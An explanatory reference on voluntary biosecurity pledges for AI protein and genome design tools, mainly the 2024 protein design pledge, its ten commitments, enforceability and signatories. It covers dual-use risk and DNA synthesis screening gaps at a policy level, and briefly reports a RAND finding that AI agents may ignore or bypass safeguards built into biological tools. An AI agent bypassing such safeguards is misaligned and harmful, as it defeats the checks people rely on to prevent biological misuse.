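# Voluntary Safety Pledges for AI-Enabled Biological Design: Who Signs and What They Promise

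## AI tools for biological design and the kinds of voluntary promise

Voluntary safety pledges for AI-enabled biological design are public promises to keep software that designs proteins and genomes from being used for harm. University scientists, research charities, DNA manufacturers and developers of large AI models have all made them. The protein design pledge of March 2024 is one of the best known. In it, researchers who build such software accepted ten commitments about how they would conduct their work. The pledges vary considerably in who backs them and how much they require. To judge one, a reader needs to know something about what the tools do and where someone could intervene before a digital design becomes a physical substance.

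### What it means to design a protein

A protein is a string of smaller molecules, called amino acids, folded into a particular shape. Living things generally use only 20 kinds of amino acid, but proteins do a wide range of jobs, such as building skin and bone, carrying cargo between cells and, as antibodies, targeting dangerous microbes (Science News, *Work on protein structure and design wins the 2024 chemistry Nobel*, 2024). A protein's shape determines what it does, and the order of its amino acids largely determines its shape. Cells read that order from DNA. Making a newly invented protein therefore usually requires DNA that encodes it, and much of the safety work in this field relies on that requirement.

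Biologists have long wanted to predict the shape a protein will fold into from its string of amino acids, and to design new strings that produce a desired shape or function. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold2 largely solved the prediction problem after training on roughly 200,000 protein structures that laboratories had determined by experiment and deposited in a public database. David Baker of the University of Washington first produced an entirely new protein by design in 2003, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Nobel Prize in Chemistry 2024* (2024), and he shared the 2024 prize with two of AlphaFold2's creators.

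AI has made biological design much faster. *Responsible AI in biotechnology* (Wheeler, 2025), a review of the field, describes tools such as RFdiffusion and Chroma, which generate candidate proteins to match a structure or property that a researcher specifies. Researchers still have to make the candidates in the laboratory and test them, and many do not work. This cycle is called design-build-test-learn. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a study by the US National Academies, concluded that AI helps most at the start of the cycle, with ideas and designs.

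Vaccine research offers a harmless example. An antigen is the component of a vaccine that the immune system learns to recognise. It makes a poor product if it falls apart easily or if cells produce little of it. Clara Schoeder's laboratory at Leipzig University uses computational design to make antigens more stable and increase their yield, then tests successive versions in experimental and preclinical models. She described the work at a policy event covered in *Biodesign in Focus* (2025) by Rosetta Commons, a community of laboratories that develops protein-modelling software.

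### Specialised tools and general-purpose models

RFdiffusion and AlphaFold2 are AI-enabled biological tools, which are models trained on biological data, such as protein or DNA sequences, to predict or design biological molecules or systems. Their inputs and outputs are sequences and structures, so they can't plan an experiment or explain why one failed. A general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot, can handle many kinds of task, including explaining failed experiments. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review written with advisers from over 30 countries, cites a study in which one such model, OpenAI's o3, outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols.

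The concern with a biological tool is mainly what a capable user might design, while the concern with a chatbot is more how far a less capable user might get. For years these concerns stayed separate because the biological tools were hard to use. A user had to know which tool suited the job, prepare the inputs correctly, often type commands rather than click, and interpret technical output.

AI agents, which are general-purpose models that can plan and operate other software, are lowering that barrier because they can now run some biological tools for a user. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) cites a June 2026 assessment by RAND, a US research institute, in which agents managed the first steps of choosing and operating several such tools. The Forum, an industry body of AI developers, calls its account of the risks preliminary, and much of it concerns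 what agents may do later. But the risk it describes is already awkward for voluntary promises, because it arises when somebody combines an agent with a biological tool, while a protein designer's pledge covers the tool and an AI company's policy covers the agent. The brief also cites a July 2026 RAND study, which suggests that safeguards inside individual tools are unlikely to be enough, because agents may ignore or bypass them.

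Most biological AI tools have no safeguards. In a survey of 375 tools reported by Bengio and colleagues, only 3% had any. In a separate study they cite, researchers rated 23% of the highest-performing tools as having high misuse potential, and 61.5% of that group were fully open source.

Openness of this kind usually includes open weights: the developer publishes the model's parameters for anyone to download, run and alter. This lets other scientists check the work and build on it, and gives poorly funded laboratories access to the same tool as wealthy ones. But the developer cannot recall the copies once the weights are published, and users can often remove any protections that came with them.

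The alternative is managed access, under which a developer gives a tool only to users it has checked, or lets people use it only through a service it controls. Google DeepMind restricts AlphaProteo, its tool for designing proteins that bind to chosen targets, to select researchers. Managed access can also apply to research findings. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes an arrangement for the data and code behind some of the company's biosecurity research. It sorts the material into tiers by potential hazard, and approved users sign agreements, including non-disclosure terms, before they receive any data. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit, acts as steward. Getting access this way takes longer than downloading the material directly, and somebody has to pay for the process and decide who qualifies.

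### Dual use, and the step from a file to a molecule

Choosing between open and managed access is hard because harmful tools mostly look like useful ones. Protein design is highly dual-use, meaning that its knowledge and tools can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. The skill needed to stabilize a vaccine antigen, for example, is much the same as the skill that would stabilize a toxin, so a developer cannot remove the harmful capability and release the rest.

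How much danger this adds is disputed. The National Academies committee judged in 2025 that existing tools could design or redesign toxins, with harm probably limited to a local scale, and that no available tool could design a virus from scratch. The second judgement soon became less secure, as Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that researchers had used a biological model to generate a significantly modified virus, though one that infects bacteria, not people. That virus is far from a pandemic agent, and Wheeler notes that experts remain divided on whether anyone could design one effectively. Still, the result suggests that a promise based on a fixed list of what AI cannot do will become outdated.

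A biological design does no harm while it remains a file. The National Academies committee contrasts this with deepfakes and misinformation, which can do damage as soon as they exist in digital form. A harmful protein or virus has to be physically made, which takes materials, equipment and skill that design software does not necessarily supply, though automated laboratories may in time ease some of these requirements. Baker, who helped bring about the 2024 pledge, said in an interview quoted in OODA Loop's *Dozens of Top Scientists Sign Effort to Prevent A.I. Bioweapons* that protein design is only the first step. Someone then has to synthesise the DNA and move the design into the real world, he said, and "that is the appropriate place to regulate."

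Many laboratories order DNA from specialist companies, which make it to the sequence a customer sends. In DNA synthesis screening, the supplier checks both the sequence and the customer before shipping. It compares the sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and toxins, and it checks whether the person and the institution are real and have a plausible reason to want the material. If either check raises a concern, staff can ask questions or refuse the order.

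Screening covers only orders placed with suppliers that screen. It also works best on sequences that resemble known threats, and AI can produce sequences that do not. The National Academies committee warned that existing tools could design simple molecules, such as toxins, that might escape detection. The Frontier Model Forum cites newer tests in which upgraded screening software caught some AI-altered sequences of concern, but cautions that the software will need continual updating. A design is harmless until somebody makes it, but relying on that fact for safety means depending heavily on screening, which the designers do not run themselves.

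### Five kinds of voluntary instrument

People use the word "pledge" loosely for several arrangements that work in different ways.

A pledge in the strict sense commits the people who sign it. The protein designers who signed *Community Values, Guiding Principles, and Commitments for the Responsible Development of AI* (2024) promised, among other things, to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that follow industry-standard screening practices. The document also has a separate list of supporters, who endorse the text without being signatories.

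Funders who sign the *Bio Funders Compact* (2024), from the US non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), agree among other things to review research proposals for biological risk before paying for them and to check afterwards that the researchers follow good practice. Through grant agreements, the compact's terms may also apply to scientists who have never heard of it.

In an industry protocol, competing firms agree to carry out the same task to the same minimum standard. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, a group of DNA suppliers, do this when they screen orders. Because a protocol describes steps, an outsider with access to the records could in principle check whether a company had followed them. A protocol also gives careful firms a little protection against losing business to less careful rivals, but only if those rivals have joined.

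Signers of a statement or open letter ask somebody else to act. A June 2026 letter, for example, supports making DNA synthesis screening and record-keeping mandatory by law. Signing it publicly may carry political weight, but signers can do so without changing anything in their own laboratories or companies. A long list of names is therefore evidence of opinion and shouldn't be counted as evidence of changed conduct.

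Finally, an AI company may publish a safety framework, a policy on which capabilities of its models trigger which safeguards. These triggers are called capability thresholds, and in biology they typically concern how much a model could help someone trying to make a weapon. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025. Each company writes its own framework and applies it to itself, without co-signatories. Most of these arrangements remain voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to require some of the practices by law.

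Some documents mix these categories. For instance, the protein designers list support for policies that would require screening as one way to carry out their commitment on buying DNA, so a promise about their own purchases is also partly a request to lawmakers.

### Five questions to put to each promise

A pledge can bind fewer parties than the names on it suggest. The professors and company scientists who signed the protein design pledge did so as individuals, so a university listed beside a signer's name has not itself promised anything. GeekWire, a technology news site, reported at the time that a signature did not imply endorsement by the signer's employer.

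What signatories are bound to do depends partly on how each commitment is worded. The promise to buy DNA only from suppliers that screen is specific, and invoices would show whether a laboratory had kept it. Deciding whether research is "likely to cause overall harm" takes judgement, and two honest scientists could disagree about the same project. The protein designers also let each signatory carry out the commitments in whatever way is appropriate for them, which made the text easier for a varied group to accept but made it harder to hold signatories to their commitments.

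The organisers of the protein design pledge did not intend to enforce it, GeekWire reported. Funders who join the compact can report their progress to one another at a Bio Funders Forum, according to NTI's *International Bio Funders Compact*, the web page that accompanies the text. Bengio and colleagues find no established mechanism for validating an AI company's pre-release decision that the remaining risk is acceptable. They also find little evidence on how well such practices work in the real world, partly because few incidents get reported.

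The Bio Funders Compact suggests clauses that let a funder suspend or end a grant after a researcher commits a major violation of the grant's terms, which is a serious penalty for a laboratory. The compact sets out no penalty for a funder that signs it and then skips its reviews.

The last question, which is easy to overlook when signing, is who can change the text. The protein designers promise to revise their principles and commitments "as needed" but state no procedure for agreeing on revisions. The compact's wording may change in consultation with its signatories. A company can rewrite its own safety framework without asking anyone, including by raising a threshold that one of its models is about to reach.

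## The ten commitments of the 2024 protein design pledge

The protein design pledge grew out of a meeting in Seattle on 25 October 2023, a week before the British government's AI Safety Summit. The University of Washington's Institute for Protein Design, which Baker directs, hosted academics, companies, charities and officials to discuss AI's effects on their field. The institute's *Results from our summit on responsible AI* (2023) lists specialists in cybersecurity, emergency response and DNA synthesis among the participants, along with the White House science office. After the meeting, the institute planned to help write voluntary guidelines for researchers.

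Ian Haydon, the institute's head of communications, told GeekWire that the "explicit model" for the Seattle summit was the 1975 meeting at Asilomar, in California. Biologists there drew up guidelines for the safe use of recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined together from different sources.

In January 2024 Baker and the Harvard geneticist George Church described some of the Seattle discussion in a *Science* editorial, *Protein design meets biosecurity* (Baker and Church, 2024). They wrote that participants saw DNA manufacture as a key control point, and that one recommendation from the meeting was to screen and log every synthesised sequence. Investigators could then trace a new biological threat back to the order that produced it. The pledge, published two months later, included screening but not logging.

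Ten people prepared the text of *Community Values, Guiding Principles, and Commitments for the Responsible Development of AI*. Jeffrey Gray of Johns Hopkins University and Alexander Rives of New York University were researchers. Haydon and Lynda Stuart worked at the institute, Samuel Curtis at Rosetta Commons, and Claudia Emerson at a McMaster University institute for ethics and policy. Andrew Hebbeler came from the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), a charity that funds vaccine development, and Claire Qureshi from Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder. The other two were Sarah Carter and Nicholas Randolph. Only Gray and Rives appear on the April 2025 list of signatories, probably because the organisers meant signing for researchers who develop these tools. Five of the others are on the list of supporters, and three are on neither list.

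More than 90 researchers had signed the pledge when it was published on 8 March 2024 at Winter RosettaCon, a biomolecular engineering conference in Boston, according to Cosmic Log's *Scientists back AI principles for biomolecular design* (2024).

### Research aims and DNA orders

Each commitment is a single sentence beginning "We will", followed by a list of ways to carry it out. The drafters describe these as possible strategies and say the lists are not exhaustive. Signatories therefore commit to the sentence but can treat the strategies as advice.

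Commitment 1 is the broadest. Signatories promise to do research "for the benefit of society" and to refrain from research likely to cause overall harm or enable misuse of their technologies. They can do this by pursuing work that generates new knowledge, promotes health or sustainability, or otherwise advances human progress, and by consulting governments, funders and civil society. Almost any protein design project generates new knowledge, so that part is easy to meet. The promise of restraint is more demanding, but outsiders could recognise only a flagrant breach, because a project that someone decided not to start leaves no trace. The word "overall" also allows scientists to accept some harm if they expect larger benefits.

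Commitment 2 is to support efforts to prepare for and respond to infectious disease outbreaks and other emergencies. Signatories might join response teams, study priority pathogens, or work on producing tests, drugs and vaccines faster. South Korea and the United Kingdom had already approved a COVID-19 vaccine based on computationally designed proteins, according to *Response to NIST Request for Information (RFI) on Safety Considerations* (Curtis, Johnson and colleagues, 2024), a submission to a US standards agency. Outsiders can find work like this in the scientific literature, but they can't show that a laboratory that has done none of it has broken its pledge, because the laboratory can say it will help in the next emergency.

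Commitment 3, the promise to buy DNA only from suppliers that screen, is much easier to check. It relies on a standard that the suppliers maintain. Laboratories could share a list of suitable suppliers, journals could make screening a condition of publication, and signatories could support laws that require it. Science publishers, who could act on the suggestion about journals, attended the Seattle summit, according to the Institute for Protein Design's *Responsible AI in Protein Science*. Baker has since supported such laws by signing the June 2026 letter to the US government that The Decoder covered in *AI can now coach amateur virologists*.

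Once people agree on which suppliers qualify, a laboratory's invoices show whether it used them. A funder could ask to see the invoices, and a journal could require authors to name their supplier, but the pledge gives no outsider a right to the records.

The promise is also narrower than it may look, because it covers only a signatory's own purchases. Most people would not expect an attack to start in a well-known protein design laboratory. Someone who downloads the laboratory's software has made no such promise and can buy DNA anywhere. Nor does a commitment about synthesis "services" clearly extend to benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the user's own laboratory. Baker and Church wanted screening to cover those as well. The promise may have a larger effect on the market, since suppliers that don't screen have a reason to start if enough laboratories refuse to buy from them.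 That is worth having, but this commitment, the easiest to verify, does little directly to stop misuse. The promise to avoid harmful research does address misuse directly, but it is nearly impossible to verify.

Commitment 4 is to support better screening. Protein designers can build AI tools that detect hazardous sequences, or join secure red-team exercises, in which authorised testers look for gaps in a safeguard so that its operators can close them. Curtis and colleagues thought their field was particularly suited to this work but had too little funding, infrastructure or incentive to do it. They suggested competitions, which protein scientists have used since 1994 to measure progress in predicting structures. Outsiders can see any tools that are published, but red-team findings often have to stay confidential. Because "support" also sets no minimum, it is hard for outsiders to distinguish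 a signatory who does very little from one who helps in private.

### Meetings, reports and disclosures

Four of the commitments concern how signatories deal with colleagues, authorities and the public. In commitment 7, they promise to review the field's capabilities and risks at regular, secure meetings with regulators and other interested parties. The drafters appointed nobody to convene these meetings and did not say how often to hold them. CEPI, Rosetta Commons and others have since brought scientists and policymakers together to discuss the pledge. Outsiders can learn that such a meeting took place, but if the organisers keep it secure, they won't learn whether anybody raised an awkward finding or how the others responded.

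Commitment 8 is to report concerning research practices. This was part of the plan early on. When the Institute for Protein Design announced the results of the summit, it gave an obligation to make such reports as its example of what guidelines might achieve. Signatories can use "appropriate systems" to report a person's intent to use protein design for harm, or tell "appropriate authorities" about practices of concern, including failures to obey the law. The pledge doesn't name the systems or the authorities, so a doctoral student worried about a supervisor's project would have to work out alone where to go. Outsiders can hardly judge compliance, because a year without reports might mean that nothing happened or that nobody reported it.

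Disclosure is easier to observe. Under commitment 9, signatories communicate the benefits and risks of their research, for example by describing risks and protective measures when they publish software, or by answering regulators' questions. The *Biosecurity Statements Repository*, last updated in July 2025, collects such statements from developers of biological tools. Its entry for AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's successor to AlphaFold2, shows that the developers acknowledged dual-use risk and involved experts in their assessment. Anyone can check that a statement exists, but judging whether it is candid takes more knowledge, and a developer could satisfy commitment 9 by copying a sentence from a previous paper.

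Commitment 10 is to revise the principles and commitments as needed and share them with new members of the field. Suggested ways to do this include going through them with students, discussing responsible conduct at conferences and joining community-wide reviews. The public could see changes to the text, but generally not what professors tell new students about it.

### Commitment 5 and the decision to release a model

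The two remaining commitments concern the software. In commitment 5, signatories promise to continuously evaluate the capabilities of their protein design software and to "seek to identify and mitigate all meaningful safety and security risks." The suggested steps are for developers to test a system before publishing it, resolve the meaningful risks they find, and limit its release if they cannot resolve them.

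The wording gives developers a lot of discretion. "Seek" makes this a promise of effort, so a developer who looked carefully and missed something has still kept it. The pledge doesn't define "meaningful", so the developer decides what it means in each case. Limiting release also appears only among the suggestions, although the principles that come before the commitments state it more firmly.

Under those principles, scientists with relevant expertise should carry out the assessment and consider the model, its weights, its training data and the methods behind it. They should also assess what Curtis and colleagues call marginal risk, which is the risk a release would add to those that already exist. If several published tools already do the same thing about as well, another may add very little. This approach sensibly avoids blaming a new tool for old dangers, but many small additions can add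 up to a large risk even if no single developer's decision looked reckless.

The principles also favour publication. Under the openness principle, decisions about release should start from scientific openness, and developers should limit access only to systems whose risks are identified, meaningful and unresolved. The signatories say they believe the benefits of openly sharing scientific methods strongly outweigh the potential risks. They add that safety and security risks "should never be overstated" or become an unjustified excuse for limiting open science, but the pledge has no matching warning against understating those risks.

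The field's recent disputes help explain that imbalance. Baker and Church had already urged funders, publishers and policymakers to discourage scientists from using biosecurity as an excuse to withhold new methods. Some researchers suspected companies of doing this. Google DeepMind cited possible unsafe uses when it withheld the weights of AlphaMissense, a model that predicts the effects of genetic mutations, but Curtis and colleagues report that some people in the field doubted this was the only reason. *Nature* then published the AlphaFold 3 paper without code or weights. Scientists protested in an open letter, after which a company employee announced that the weights would follow within six months. Sceptics took the quick change as a sign that the original reason for withholding them was not very strong.

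Curtis and colleagues also surveyed about 54 people, mostly at one European conference. Most who answered the relevant question did not find past safety justifications for restricting protein design tools credible, but opinions varied widely on whether such restrictions are sometimes justified. The sample is small, and many respondents may use these tools without building them, but the results suggest that distrust of particular decisions was more common than opposition to all restrictions.

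Suppose a laboratory has built a model that is unusually good at predicting how tightly a viral protein binds to a receptor on human cells. The model could help scientists anticipate dangerous variants of a virus and develop treatments. One member of the team wants to publish the weights. She argues that openness is the starting point, that other tools make similar predictions, and that withholding the model on a hunch would overstate the risk, since nobody has shown that it adds a serious danger. Her colleague wants to restrict access. He says their own evaluation found a capability that worries him, and they cannot remove it without ruining the model for legitimate users. Both can quote the pledge accurately, but they disagree about whether the risk is meaningful, which the drafters left for them to decide.

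A laboratory that withholds a model's weights unnecessarily slows down other scientists, who cannot check its results or build on them, but it can still publish the weights later. If it publishes them by mistake, it cannot get them back. The promise to evaluate "continuously" therefore offers less protection for an open-weight model, because its developers may discover a problem when they can do little about it.

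*AI and biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues, 2024), a policy article in *Science*, describes how the developers of Evo, a model trained on genomes, took a precaution against misuse before they published its weights. Within weeks, other scientists had produced a version to which that precaution no longer applied. The viruses involved were benign, and nobody reported any harm. But a developer who had recorded Evo's risk as resolved on the day of release would soon have had to reassess it.

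A reliable test might settle some of these arguments. In December 2024, nine months after the pledge appeared, Curtis and colleagues knew of no common method for evaluating biological AI models for risk, and no developer who had decided beforehand what test result would require action. Without such a threshold, people who want to publish can see the results before deciding what counts as acceptable. Wheeler found in February 2025 that nobody had publicly reported direct tests of biological design tools' potential for misuse.

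Tests designed for chatbots are hard to apply to protein models. An evaluator can check whether a chatbot refuses a request whose wording reveals a harmful purpose, but cannot tell from an amino acid sequence why someone wants it. A structure-prediction model that withheld some predictions would also be failing at its main scientific task.

Commitment 6 addresses this lack of methods. Signatories promise to support better ways of evaluating their software by studying the risks in theory, developing evaluation frameworks together, criticising existing ones, and working with experts from other fields. Outsiders could look for the resulting papers and frameworks but could not easily tell which signatories had failed to contribute. Until this work produces a method that developers accept, commitment 5 requires them to measure risk without an agreed way of doing so.

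Limiting a release is also harder for some signatories than for others, and the pledge encourages it in some cases without providing the means. A company can offer managed access, but a small academic group may lack the staff and computers for it, and Curtis and colleagues warn that compulsory access controls could leave such a group's model unavailable to anyone. NTI's *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools* (Carter et al., 2024) proposes a shared platform where legitimate users could work with these tools under oversight, which would give laboratories with access to it a realistic option between publishing everything and publishing nothing.

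### "Appropriate for them"

The pledge lets signatories act on each of the ten commitments "in ways that are appropriate for them." A scientist who only writes code may never order DNA, for example, and someone who designs industrial enzymes has less to offer in an epidemic than someone who designs vaccines.

The clause is about how signatories act, and reading it as permission to skip a commitment would be a stretch. But each signatory alone decides what is appropriate. A developer who considers the possible dangers and asks two colleagues for their opinions before publishing has arguably evaluated the software, as has one who spends three months on structured tests with outside virologists.

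Nobody is responsible for telling these two apart. The pledge has no auditor, no reporting requirement, no deadline for signatories to act, and no procedure for hearing complaints or removing names. The Institute for Protein Design nevertheless describes the standards as "creating obligations" to report concerning practices and buy DNA responsibly. They are obligations in the sense that if colleagues found out a scientist had ignored them, that scientist could lose their respect.

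The drafters seem to have known the text was unfinished. In the principles, signatories agree to help develop the "detailed processes" needed to carry out their commitments, and Haydon told GeekWire at the launch that implementation was "the next and most important step." He expected researchers to work closely with funders, publishers and policymakers. Those groups have powers the pledge lacks, such as refusing a grant or rejecting a paper.

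Signatories who keep their commitments might still struggle to prove it. *Verifiable Audit Trails for AI-Enabled Biological Design Tools* (Berke, Kilian and colleagues, 2026), a RAND paper, notes that people can alter traditional records of design work and that these records differ from one tool to another, so DNA suppliers and regulators have no trustworthy history of how a design was made. It proposes records that follow a design across several tools and reveal any later tampering. Auditors could use such records, but someone would still have to appoint the auditors.

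### The case for a promise without enforcement, and the case against

The pledge's loose terms probably helped it spread. A week after the launch it had 154 signatories, according to Rosetta Commons' *A global commitment to the responsible development of AI tools* (2024). UW Medicine's *Protein designers join call for responsible AI development* (2024) reported that the early signatories came from more than 20 countries. No national regulator could have reached all of them, and an international agreement would have taken far longer than the four and a half months between the summit and the pledge's publication.

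People may also take rules more seriously when they come from colleagues who know the work, and Rosetta Commons told its members that scientists in their own community had led the effort. In *Security challenges by AI-assisted protein design* (Hunter, 2024), Margaret Kosal, a biosecurity specialist at Georgia Tech, says that researchers often have little say in their universities' research-security programmes, which can produce policies nobody can implement. The case for rules made by colleagues is slightly weaker here because only two of the ten drafters signed the pledge and several of the others worked in policy, ethics or funding, though many of the signatories do build the tools.

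Flexible commitments also suited a field that was changing quickly. Baker and Church feared that overly restrictive AI regulation would hold back protein design, and they thought the field's highly specialised tools should make the risks easier to manage. Haydon likewise argued that safeguards for large language models would not necessarily suit molecular biology. No accepted test was available in March 2024, so a detailed requirement would have been based on guesswork. A general promise to evaluate can remain in place while researchers improve the methods, but it depends on them doing so.

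Bloomfield and colleagues welcomed the pledge as a "crucial first step" but did not think it was enough on its own. Two of them, Anita Cicero and Tom Inglesby, are on its list of supporters. They argued that society does not rely on scientists' voluntary promises to protect people in medical research or to keep live Ebola virus contained, and they saw no reason to treat the most advanced biological models differently. Academics face pressure to publish quickly, model developers often lack biosecurity expertise, and there is no standard way to evaluate the risk. Bloomfield and colleagues wanted governments to require independent evaluation of a narrow class of models before release.

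The points about publishing pressure and missing expertise are strong because they apply even to sincere signatories. A scientist who fully intends to keep commitment 5 can still underestimate a danger outside her specialty when she is rushing to meet a conference deadline.

The lack of a standard evaluation is also a problem for the critics, because a government examiner would need one. Bloomfield and colleagues would choose which models to examine partly by the amount of computing used in training. Curtis and colleagues consider that a poor guide in biology, where small models sometimes match or outperform much larger ones. A legal requirement would not remove the scientific uncertainty, but it would give the decision to someone who gains nothing from publishing the model.

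Safety also depends on DNA screening, which Haydon told Hunter was the most practical place to catch mistakes and deter bad actors. Baker has argued much the same. If they are right, a poor decision to release a model need not lead to harm. Inglesby, interviewed for the same article, was more cautious, saying that even screening required by law would not be an absolute barrier and that a harmful design published openly remains available worldwide. Wheeler told Hunter that states could make DNA without using suppliers that screen, so controls on the design tools would deter them better. The less screening can catch, the more safety depends on commitment 5, under which the person who built the model also decides whether it is safe to release.

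The drafters could also have asked signatories to publish a short note each year naming their DNA suppliers and describing the tests they ran before each release. This would not have required an enforcer, and most laboratories could have written the note in an afternoon. Scientists would still have made every decision, but colleagues, funders and journals could have seen which signatories had acted on the pledge. Some people might have declined to sign on those terms, though it is hard to know how many.

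## Who signed the protein design pledge, and who only supported it

The organisers of the protein design pledge keep two public lists, one of signatories and one of supporters. Signatories accept the ten commitments. Supporters endorse the text but promise nothing under it, because the commitments are things "we as signatories" agree to do. Ian Haydon told GeekWire at the launch that researchers could sign if they were actively developing AI to predict or design the structures of biological molecules. Anyone could become a supporter.

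Listing signatories and supporters separately makes sense given what the commitments require. A health-policy analyst has no protein design software to release, so promising to test it before release would not change what she does. If people like her could sign, the number of signatories would grow without any change in how anyone builds or publishes a tool.

The Institute for Protein Design also seems to expect signatories to be senior. It describes them as scientists who lead research teams and invites "all senior researchers in the field" to join them. Team leaders usually decide what a laboratory buys and when it publishes, so their signatures are the most useful. But students and junior staff often write much of the software, and most of them will know of the pledge only through a supervisor who has signed it.

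Neither the pledge nor GeekWire's report describes any check on whether people chose the right list. The supporters include Andrew Buchanan of the drug company AstraZeneca and Lurong Pan of Ainnocence, which uses AI to discover drugs. The lists give names and affiliations but don't explain why people chose one list over the other. Buchanan and Pan may not have considered themselves active developers, or they may have preferred to endorse the text without taking on its commitments.

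### From 90 names to 186

More than 90 researchers had signed when the pledge came out on 8 March 2024. GeekWire soon updated its figure to more than 100 as more people signed. A week after the launch, Rosetta Commons told its members that 154 scientists from 28 countries had signed. The Institute for Protein Design gives a figure of over 170 for 2024, and the version of the pledge dated 24 April 2025 has 186 signatories and 48 supporters. Nobody seems to have published a later count.

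The figure of 154 probably combines the two lists. Rosetta Commons named Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, and Raj Panjabi, a former White House biosecurity official, among the signatories. But both are on the April 2025 list of supporters, and GeekWire had described LeCun as a supporter from the start.

The country counts are also evidence that some of the earlier 154 were supporters rather than signatories. The 186 signatories of April 2025 came from 23 countries, going by the first country beside each name. Supporters add Argentina, Botswana, Eswatini, Ethiopia and Zimbabwe, bringing the total to 28, the same as the earlier figure. If all 154 had been signatories, the list would have gained 32 names over the next year while losing five countries, which seems unlikely. The exact match may still be a coincidence, because both lists could have changed in between.

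If the figure of 154 includes supporters, fewer people than that had agreed to the commitments by mid-March, and more did so later in 2024 than the published totals indicate. Growth then slowed, with a net gain of at most 15 people between the institute's count of over 170 and the April 2025 list.

### Where the signatories work

The breakdown below is this reference's own count, based on the affiliations in *Community Values, Guiding Principles, and Commitments for the Responsible Development of AI* as of 24 April 2025. Anyone who lists a company counts under companies, including five people who also list a university. Investment firms count as companies, and the three US national laboratories and Japan's National Institute of Infectious Diseases count as government laboratories.

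| Employer listed | Signatories | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| University or research institute | 136 | 73% | University of Washington, Harvard University, Max Planck Institute of Biochemistry |
| Company | 43 | 23% | Microsoft, Ginkgo Bioworks, Merck |
| Government laboratory | 4 | 2% | Los Alamos National Laboratory, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory |
| Charity or other non-profit | 3 | 2% | Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, Cultivarium |

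Some of these classifications are debatable. The first row includes public research bodies such as the Spanish National Research Council because their main work is science, though governments fund them. Counting the clearest cases as government instead would raise that total to about ten but barely change the overall distribution. Academics make up nearly three-quarters of the signatories, and most of the others work for companies.

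The 43 company signatories work at 32 firms, and 24 of those firms have only one person on the list. Ginkgo Bioworks, which engineers cells for other businesses, has the most, with four. Generate Biomedicines, which designs protein drugs with AI, has three. Microsoft, Merck and the protein-design company Profluent have two each. Stef van Grieken is the only signatory from Cradle, which sells protein-design software.

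Several of these people have built tools important to the field. Wheeler credits Chroma to a team whose first-named author is John Ingraham of Generate Biomedicines, and RFdiffusion came from David Baker's laboratory. A promise about releasing software means most when the people making it have software to release, so the list is stronger than its modest length suggests.

The United States accounts for 101 of the 186 signatories, again going by the first country listed. The United Kingdom has 16, Germany nine, and France and Canada seven each. Six signatories work in China, all at universities or research institutes, and no signatory lists a Chinese company. South America has one signatory, in Chile, while India and Africa have none. The drafters promised to work toward "greater inclusion of the global community", but these gaps remained a year later.

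### What an employer's name beside a signature means

The pledge lists each signatory's institution, but none of those institutions is a party to it. UW Medicine said this in its press release, even though one of its institutes had convened the Seattle summit. In one of the guiding principles, signatories also agree to follow, "as individuals", their governments' commitments on responsible AI.

This arrangement is common. A statement on AI and biology from NTI (2025), which calls on governments, industry and others to develop safeguards, likewise lists affiliations for identification only. Individual signatures are quick to collect because a scientist can usually decide within a few days whether to sign. If a university or a drug company had to sign, its lawyers would probably want to know what "meaningful" risk meant and who would decide. After a year of negotiation, the organisers might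 have signed up only a few institutions or none.

But how much an individual can do to keep the pledge depends on their job. For example, a protein engineer at a large drug company who signs it promises to buy DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders. If her purchasing department chooses the supplier, she can argue for one that screens and refuse to place an order elsewhere. Her promise doesn't bind her colleagues, and if she leaves, she is still bound by it but the company can carry on as before.

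A professor who runs a laboratory is often better able to keep the same promise, because she generally controls the laboratory's budget and has the main say over when its software is released. The 136 academic signatures may therefore govern more decisions than the 43 from companies, although companies often have more money and computing power. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, is senior enough to influence how the company handles biological research, but his signature doesn't commit Microsoft to anything.

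Affiliations can also be incomplete. At the launch, GeekWire described one early supporter, Mark Dybul, as chief executive of Renovaro Biosciences. The 2025 list gives only his affiliation with Georgetown University Medical Center. He may have changed jobs, but professors often advise or own companies while listing only their university. The figure of 43 therefore counts only people who listed a company, and the number with a commercial interest is probably higher.

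As with companies, people who work at government institutions have signed, but no government, ministry or agency has. Three signatories work at Argonne, Los Alamos and Pacific Northwest, which are US Department of Energy laboratories, and a fourth works at the Japanese institute. The White House science office took part in the Seattle summit. Horvitz and the Nobel laureate Frances Arnold were also on the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology when they signed, and Arnold was its co-chair. These connections may have helped the organisers get officials in Washington to listen, but they do not oblige the US government to do anything.

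### The supporters

Far fewer of the 48 supporters are laboratory scientists. About ten list a company and about a dozen a university, and most of the others come from charities, policy institutes, and industry or public-health bodies. The policy specialists include Jaime Yassif of NTI and two people from RAND. Amy Bernard of the Kavli Foundation and Claire Qureshi of Sentinel Bio work for research funders. Several supporters are listed with a former post, such as director of the US Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority or member of the South African parliament.

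Five people on the smaller list of supporters work in African countries, mostly in public health, and have a clear interest in how the field prepares for epidemics. None of the 186 signatories works in Africa, so a reader who looks only at their list could conclude that nobody there had taken part.

A person's own work seems to have mattered more than their employer in which list they joined. Ginkgo Bioworks has four signatories and two supporters. The epidemic-vaccine charity CEPI has one person on each list: Newton Wahome signed, and Andrew Hebbeler, who helped draft the text, is a supporter. At the University of Washington, Baker signed, while Lynda Stuart, who then ran the institute he directs, joined as a supporter.

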